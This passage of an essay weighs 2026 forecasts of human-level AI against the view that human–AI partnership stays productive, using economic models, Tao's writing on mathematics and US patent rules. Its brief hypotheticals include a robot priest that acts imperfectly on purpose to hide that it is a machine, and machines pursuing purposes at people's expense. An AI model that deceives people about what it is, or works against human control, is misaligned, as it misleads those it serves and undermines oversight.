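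Anthropic also blacked out the most important evidence in METR's report, saying it would help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. The economists and METR could both be partly right, because companies spend money on staff and on computers for experiments as well as on training runs.

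In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below one half, but he would be surprised not to see something close to such a system by the end of 2028.

### Asking experts

Surveys don't depend on a single model, but the reasoning behind the opinions they collect is hard to inspect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The poll's milestone is a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

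The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. News reports tend to give 2050 as the date by which experts think the chance is even, but it depends on the milestone arriving this century at all. Multiplying the figures gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the even chance comes at around 2057. (This is approximate, since medians from different questions do not combine exactly.)

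The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before the mathematical results of that summer and autumn and before METR's report. Its forecasts were already lagging behind progress. Experts predicted that the longest 80 per cent horizon reached by any model by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Claude Mythos came within half an hour of both forecasts on 8 May, while the poll was still open. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but a horizon that doubled every four months would have reached eight hours around the end of October 2026.

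The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Those asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047. For those asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

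### Forecasts that proved too slow

Isaacson's remark describes people who expected too much, but in 2026 forecasters erred by expecting too little. The Hindustan Times reported that some had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. About a month before Alpöge announced his proof, Tao suggested that it might be solved by 2050. He was speaking of people working with AI, so he underestimated what they could do together as well as what AI could do.

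ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports ARC Prize results from November in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The March scores were therefore not proof of a lasting human advantage.

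Both results came earlier than expected, but they concern problems in which a machine can check whether it has succeeded, so they don't imply that human-level AI will arrive equally far ahead of expectations. Mowshowitz describes the same Astra model as very good at extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants, a skill that puzzle scores don't measure.

Some people also remember surprising successes better than forecasts that came true on time or have yet to come true. Even so, forecasts based on what AI cannot currently do have done poorly for several years. Forecasts based on measured trends have done better, though the trends have steepened.

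### A date for what?

Mowshowitz complains that people who quote "timelines" often mean different events. Current milestones differ in what the machine must do and in what forecasters compare it with.

| Milestone | What the machine must do | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-month time horizon | Complete half of well-defined software tasks that take a person 167 hours | 2030, on METR's original trend |
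| Automated Coder | Be worth more to a company than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, in April) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Do better research, without people, than the best human team without AI | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top experts at virtually all intellectual work | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
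| The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90 per cent of tasks, on sale at a limited price | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if this century |

Some of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts comes from these definitions. An AI that can do AI research need not be able to run a law firm, and a company can have a system for some time before it sells one cheaply. The panel's milestone also requires most of the panel to agree that it has been reached, which may take longer. Lifland's group also assumes that no government or company intervenes to slow progress.

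Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything within about a year, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20 per cent chance of reaching its easier milestone by 2039. The dispute is mainly about whether AI that can do AI research would quickly learn everything else or be held back by slow experiments, scarce data and work that no computer can score. Economists' models of bottlenecks support the panel's slower forecast, though the pace of AI progress in 2026 supports the Lifland group's faster one.

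### The partnership view beside the forecasts

Forecasts of human–AI partnership and of human-level AI largely answer different questions, although Isaacson presented them as rival futures.

| | Partnership view | Forecasts of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team against machine | A person with the best machine does better than that machine alone | A machine alone does as well as people alone, or better |
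| Timing | No end date from Isaacson, a fairly long interim from Licklider | Dates from 2027 to the second half of the century |
| End state | People still improve the result | The machine does the work without them |

The forecasts provide almost no information about human–AI teams, because all the milestones above compare machines with people, and none compares a machine with a person using that machine. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone explicitly asks whether a company would choose the AI over the best human researchers in the world *with no AI*. It does not compare the AI alone with the AI and those researchers together, which is the comparison that matters here. A machine that outperforms a person may still produce more with that person's help, as in the earlier chair studio example, where the designer doubled the second machine's output even though it had already overtaken her.

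A machine could meet the panel's definition and leave people with even more to do. The definition lets AI fall short on a tenth of each occupation's tasks, and if nothing else can make up for a tenth of the work on a project, the project can speed up at most tenfold. A forecast of parity therefore does not settle the Licklider test, since the partnership between people and machines can be most productive just before or after parity.

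The two views can both be right at different times. In chess, human–engine teams kept beating engines for years after an engine beat the world champion, while in Go any such period was very short. If machines match researchers in 2027, a partnership period as long as in chess would last into the 2040s, while one as short as in Go would end before 2030. If machines match researchers in 2050, most scientists working today could spend their whole careers in partnership with AI, and Isaacson would in practice be right about their working lives.

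In *Terence Tao*, Patel asked Tao when AI would do frontier mathematics as well as the best people, and Tao's answer gave a reason to expect the longer interim. He said that mathematicians once spent their days solving differential equations and drawing up tables of logarithms, and that they moved on to other problems when machines took over both jobs. He expected that within a decade AI would do much of what mathematics students now do, and that people would find this had not been the most important part. This describes the past well, but it will hold in the future only as long as mathematicians can move on to work that machines cannot take over first. Tao also said that AI was complementary "currently", and that replacing people would take further breakthroughs.

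The views conflict over the end state. Licklider expected machines to dominate eventually and still thought the partnership worth building, so a person can consistently accept both the November forecasts and the case for working with AI today. But if a machine can do all research as well without people as with them, a partnership cannot "indefinitely" do better. A forecast with a date can be shown wrong by the end of that year. No number of successful partnerships can confirm "indefinitely", but the claim is refuted for a given task if the machine alone lastingly matches the team, as appears to have happened in modern chess.

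The speed of progress in these forecasts indirectly challenges the partnership view. Chess players had years to learn when to overrule their engines. If AI speeds up the development of its successors as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, each new model may replace the last before researchers have learned where it goes wrong.

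## What people would still contribute if machines did every task better

Suppose the fastest forecasts are right, and a machine can soon do every part of research better than any person, including choosing the problem and checking the result. Suppose also that it does better every time, not just on average, so no person ever catches an error it would have missed or has a good idea it would not have had. People's skills would then add nothing to research.

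People might still contribute even if machines did every task better. Computing time is scarce, and even a slow helper saves some of it. The work may be meant to benefit a person, whose wishes then determine what counts as a good result. Somebody may have to understand the work, take responsibility for it, or sign the patent application. Some customers also prefer things made by people. These all give people a role, but few make a human–machine team more inventive than the machine alone.

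### Comparative advantage

Economists usually start with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in the nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. Two parties can gain by dividing the work even if one does everything better, because the better one has limited time and must give up one job to do another.

Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 and yields either 10 designs or 10 reviews of designs. A person is much slower at both.

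| | Designs per hour | Reviews per hour | Designs given up for one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The machine is 100 times as fast as the person at designing but only 10 times as fast at reviewing, so she should review. An hour of her reviewing saves six minutes of computing, which costs $0.10, so nobody who can buy computing would pay her more than that for the hour. If she spent the hour designing instead, she would save 36 seconds of computing, worth one cent.

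A company that runs 1,000 computers for an hour and reviews each design once gets 5,000 reviewed designs. One person's help raises that to 5,000.5, but another ten cents' worth of computing would also have produced the extra half. The company could therefore still invent without her, even though her work is useful.

A better machine does not make her work more valuable either. If it became ten times as fast at both jobs and still cost $1 an hour, an hour of her reviewing would still free enough computing for one more design, but that design would cost one cent instead of ten. By this measure she substitutes for computing rather than complementing it. Even the ten-cent figure assumes that working with her costs nothing. Reviewing a design takes the machine six minutes, so if it redid her reviews to check them, it would use up all the computing time she had saved.

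Suppose a worker's hour is always worth a tenth of the price of an hour of computing. If computing were so scarce that an hour of it cost $500, she could earn $50. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the hope that such scarcity would keep human work valuable, using a common comparison of people with ants. A superintelligence might still find it worthwhile to trade with the ants, because its own time has other uses.

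### Models of work after human-level AI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a whole economy on this reasoning. He assumes that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all useful work with computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. If the economy cannot grow without every kind of work, output approaches:

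*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *c*₁*H*₁ + *c*₂*H*₂ + …)

*Q* is total computing and *A* is output per unit of computing. *H*₁ is the number of people with a given skill, and *c*₁ is the computing needed to replace one of them at the task where that takes the most computing. For the reviewer, *c* is a tenth of an hour of computing for each hour she works, so her wage is ten cents an hour.

This formula adds people and computing together, whereas in the bottleneck models more machine work eventually achieved little without more human work. Restrepo's title comes from his conclusion that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

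Restrepo explains why people would not keep even one vital job to themselves. If machines did all the designing and people did all the reviewing, designs would multiply as computing grew while the number of reviews stayed the same. Unreviewed designs would pile up until it was worth having machines review too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which does not require both parties to specialise. When one party is much larger, it does both jobs, and the smaller one helps with the job where its disadvantage is smallest.

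People may keep what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. His possible examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics. People would keep this work because they do it for less than the computing would cost, so their pay can never rise above that cost.

Restrepo then extends the model to science, assuming that science needs every kind of scientific work. In ordinary models of this type, the long-run pace of technological progress depends on population growth, because ideas get harder to find and only people can look for them. With AGI, the pace equals the growth rate of computing divided by a number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If computing grows 30 per cent a year and that number is 3, technology improves 10 per cent a year, even with no scientists. Scientists add to the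 total in the same way as the reviewer.

The long run could be far off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. People's contribution becomes negligible only if computing grows enormously or machines can do human work with much less calculation than a brain uses. Machines already do arithmetic with much less. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while the brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

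A reviewer who earns ten cents an hour can still be better off than before the machine existed, because prices fall too. Without the machine, she would have needed 11 hours to make and review one design. A reviewed design now costs $0.20, or two hours' wages. Restrepo proves more generally that workers' total pay cannot end up lower than before AGI, because they could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. However, the proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy that data centres use, the workers may not be able to afford it.

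Korinek and Suh get a bleaker result for wages. They rank tasks by how much computing it takes to automate them. If there is a limit to how much computing any human task requires, machines eventually automate every task and wages collapse. In their simulations, full automation takes 20 years in one case and five in another, and wages start to fall before then. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the fall begins in year three of the faster case. Korinek and Suh's model differs from Restrepo's partly in its starting point. Restrepo's workers begin with no computing, so they can always go back to working without it, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers begin with machines that already make their labour valuable, and automation moves those machines to other work.

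Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how hard human tasks can be and enough of the work is very hard. Isaacson's "indefinitely" would require these conditions, but they contradict the assumption that a machine does every task better. Other hopeful accounts of automation also depend on some tasks remaining for people. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, describes a framework by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on workers depends on which tasks machines take. For example, accounting software automated the simple parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid.

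*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a model of firms in which people can earn more than an AI that far exceeds them in every domain. In the model, a firm pays a worker according to how many machines she lets it remove without losing output. In one simulated path, the most productive workers leave their jobs while people who coordinate others keep theirs, though the wages of both groups fall.

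All these models describe where automation might end, but they give little guidance on the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three scenarios up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

### Aims and taste

Isaacson thought people contribute more than skill. In his World Economic Forum article, he wrote that human creativity involves "values, intentions, aesthetic judgments, social emotions, and personal consciousness", and gave this as a reason for people who want to remain partners of machines to study the arts and humanities.

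Aesthetic judgement is at least partly a skill, so machines that did every task better would also have better aesthetic judgement. People could still contribute their intentions, because this does not depend on being good at anything. Suppose a machine designs houses better than any architect, and a family asks it for one. The family may know that the grandmother cannot manage stairs and that they like to cook together. If they tell the machine, they get a better house than it would have designed alone, although none of them can draw a plan, so the team passes the Licklider test.

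The family supplies information, though, and a machine can get information in other ways. It could watch how they live or predict their wishes from those of similar families. The results so far are mixed. College-age buyers liked GPT-4's product ideas better than students' ideas, but language models have been poor judges of what people like in a story.

However well a machine predicts people's wishes, the people themselves remain the authority on them. If it predicts that a family will want a blue door and they choose green, the machine was wrong. This authority does not weaken as machines improve, so it is the best candidate for a contribution that lasts "indefinitely". Exercising it requires very little, however. Someone who approves the house the machine would have built anyway has used her authority without changing the house.

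People may also discover what they want only when they see it. A customer who rejects three drafts before finding one she likes has partly formed her taste in the process, so no earlier record of her wishes would have contained it. A good enough machine might still predict her eventual taste, but it would have to predict how she would change, which is harder than learning what she already likes.

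Science depends much less on anyone's taste. Someone has to want a cure for malaria, but people have wanted one for centuries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists moral responsibility and picking questions that are important and not merely tractable among the things at which people are still better than machines. But a question is usually important because of its consequences for people or for other research, and a machine that does every task better would foresee those consequences better too.

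Some mathematicians point out that people have supplied the questions so far. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, OpenAI's release in October contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and every result in the paper's own list of AI achievements began with mathematicians who cared about the question. But an open problem is by definition one that somebody has already posed, and machines could work on such problems for a long time without needing new ones.

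Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) makes a stronger case for human curiosity by arguing that it is extremely hard to predict which research will prove useful. Questions that people pursue for their own sake may therefore have uses that no planner foresaw. This supports having many different questions. Human curiosity is one source of them, but a machine could also spend some of its time on questions with no obvious use.

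### What mathematics is for

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics and to consider what mathematicians are trying to achieve. His partial list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty. These goals used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique, attracted students to it and ended up with a textbook, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals.

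Tao thinks AI breaks the connection, and he cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds what is missing, one requirement at a time. Solutions should also be correct, so someone has to verify them, and clear enough for other mathematicians to understand. Mathematicians should then digest and accept them, and finally build them into the field's standard theory. He calls this last stage the slowest, the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up.

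This argument gives people a more secure role than any other argument does, because it makes their understanding part of the goal. If mathematics succeeds only when mathematicians understand it, machines cannot achieve that goal without them. But this would be true even if the mathematicians contributed nothing to any discovery.

Tao also writes that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people spent centuries building and rebuilding, because those theories are its training data. If machines kept needing such material, people could make future machines more inventive by digesting current proofs. That is plausible for current systems, but the mathematicians who reused OpenAI's fluid vortex did not need to know why it worked, and a machine better at every task could presumably organise its own results.

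### Understanding what machines find

In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Campante (2026) asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. He argues that as AI makes discoveries in more and more specialised areas, people who can follow those discoveries become scarcer and therefore more valuable.

Campante's evidence comes from an experiment with readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. One group tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones, while a control group saw only real pictures and guessed where the pictures came from. The first group then trusted the news less, including their own paper. Even so, they visited its site more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante concludes that when AI makes it harder to know what is true, people value any source that helps,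 even if it has become less reliable.

This shows that demand for a trusted source can rise as trust falls. It doesn't show that the source has to be human, because the readers were not choosing between the paper's journalists and a machine that could spot fakes better than they could. Campante also applies the idea to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as if mathematicians still had to establish whether it was correct. Lean had already verified the proof, but mathematicians lacked an explanation of why it worked.

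Campante anticipates the objection that people may not need to understand something that plainly works. He answers that someone must still test whether it works, so experts would move to running experiments and trials. But a machine that does every task better would also run those tests better, so experts would not be needed for them unless people refused to trust the machine's results.

A machine may also explain its own findings. Suppose engineers can use 20 of a machine's 100 discoveries unaided and 60 with a human interpreter's help, so she adds 40. If the machine learns to explain its discoveries well enough that engineers can use 55 without her and still 60 with her, she adds only 5. Better machines can therefore raise or lower the interpreter's value, depending on whether their ability to discover or to explain improves faster.

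Tao thinks machines have not yet caught up with people at explaining proofs. AI-written proofs have almost flawless grammar, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. He expects them to improve considerably if his working assumption holds, but he fears that AI will polish away signs of where the difficulty lies, such as a human author's apology or unusually careful lemma. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers. These are good reasons to distrust smooth writing, but a machine might also learn which steps readers find hard.

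Machines can therefore take over explaining, but not understanding. The Stanford Daily reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a symposium that people might outsource thinking in the next few years but "have to do the understanding" for themselves. Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can give a clear, expert talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Under that rule, a machine's discoveries would go unpublished until someone understood them.

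There are also reasons to accept the delay. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, the mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) starts from the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He observes that no vastly more capable species has ever left decisions about its own future to a less capable one, and argues that it is frighteningly important for people to keep leading every field. He says an industry that adopted his axiom would create more jobs than it could fill, and that this shortage would force AI's advance to slow.

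Loh's conclusion depends on industries choosing to adopt the axiom, and a company that expects its rivals to ignore it has a strong reason to ignore it too. Some economists reject the premise that mathematicians should stay in charge. Loh quotes Joshua Gans, who described the dispute as a loss of control by "incumbents in a scientific field". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that a baby controlling its mother is an exception to Loh's observation.

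If Loh is right, the human experts he wants would slow invention down, which he regards as a benefit. They could also improve the results in one respect, by preventing inventions that serve a machine's purposes at people's expense. But this is an argument for keeping people in control, and it would be just as strong if they never had an idea of their own. Windows on Theory makes a related point about teaching, that an educated society matters more as AI becomes more powerful if people are to keep control of their destiny.

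### Responsibility and patents

Control requires someone to answer for the results. The Leiden Declaration, as Tao quotes it, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and that mathematicians should not assign them to automated systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this kind of work becomes the main human role because, as answers become almost free to produce, people add value by deciding what is wanted and verifying the results.

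That conclusion assumes that people do the verifying. Here the machine checks better than people do, so a human check doesn't improve the result. It is useful only because a person can explain the decision, apologise or go to court. The threat of blame makes people careful, but that helps only if care lets them catch mistakes the machine would miss. Confirming that a formal statement matches what people meant is a more durable duty, because people have authority over their own intentions. Leo de Moura, a co-founder of Lean, stressed the importance of this check at the Stanford symposium.

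US patent law already reserves a role for people, because only a natural person can be an inventor. Under the Patent and Trademark Office's current *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced guidance from February 2024, that person must have conceived the invention by forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in her own mind. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or databases, even when they generate ideas. It will also refuse a priority claim based on a foreign application that names an AI as the sole inventor.

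In 2022, before the patent office issued its new guidance, a federal appeals court decided in *Thaler v. Vidal* that an AI system could not be an inventor. The court left open how to treat people who invent with AI's help, as Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026) explains. Rich and Borella (2025) describe the guidance as a change of emphasis, since the old and new versions rest on the same court decisions, and say that the office wants its examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026) confirmed in late November 2026 that the guidance still applied.

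An engineer who works out a new arrangement of parts for a lighter brake, then has an AI calculate how well it would perform, has probably conceived the invention. Another engineer might start with only the general goal of a lighter brake, ask the AI for one, and adopt the design it returns. Crowell & Moring warns businesses not to assume that someone in his position is an inventor, but it doesn't treat his acceptance of the design as ruling him out either. Courts would look at what he conceived and when.

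US patents require a human inventor, so an invention that no person conceived cannot get one. A company could still sell the invention or keep it secret, but if it published the details, others could generally copy it. If companies usually chose secrecy, the rule could leave later inventors with less published work to build on.

The rule may be easy to evade. According to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), the office normally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, and it does not generally require applicants to disclose their use of AI, though they must still disclose facts that bear on whether they deserve a patent. A company therefore has a reason to overstate its engineers' contribution.

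Where patent law requires a human inventor, an engineer who can truthfully claim to have conceived something becomes more valuable to her employer as machines do more of the conceiving. She complements the machine legally, but naming her on the application does not reduce any delay the requirement causes. If the company slows the machine down so that she can work out the design herself, the law has made the team less inventive.

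### Demand for work made by people

A potter's bowl may sell for $30 beside a slightly better machine-made one that costs $5. The buyer pays the extra $25 because a person made it. Better machines cannot remove that reason, and as machines make people richer, more buyers may be able to afford handmade goods. This demand lets people sell their work even when machines do it better. Similarly, correspondence chess still attracts players who know that an engine would beat them.

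The preference for human work is strongest where the maker is part of what people are buying, as in live performance, sport and much of art, and weak for most inventions. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a machine's better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human even in therapy, with a system that is always available, never tires and knows its patient perfectly. He may underrate patients' desire to matter to another person, but people don't choose vaccines for that reason.

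The demand also depends on buyers knowing who made what, which is already hard with images. Korinek and Suh raise the same problem for what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which society may keep for people even after machines can do them. A robot priest might behave imperfectly on purpose so that nobody noticed it was a robot. And if machine judges proved clearly fairer, leaving cases to people might become untenable.

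Enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing, but at a great loss of output. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a government that wants the fastest possible wage growth starts holding automation back in year 14. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost all that the economy could have produced. A rule that people must do the research would presumably reduce inventions in a similar way.

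In the arts, a human contribution can sometimes make a human–AI team do better than AI alone. Readers may care about a novel because its author lived through the war it describes. If she uses AI to improve her sentences, the book could outsell both her own unaided work and anything the AI wrote alone. This is synergy if success means moving readers, but it would disappear if they learned that she had only chosen the title.

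People may also value their own work even when there is no market for it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists care, friendship, citizenship, parenting and artistic practice among activities that can remain deeply valuable even when they are unpaid or machines can imitate what they produce. By that standard, a mathematician who spends a year working through a proof that a machine found first has not wasted her time, even though she has added no new theorem.
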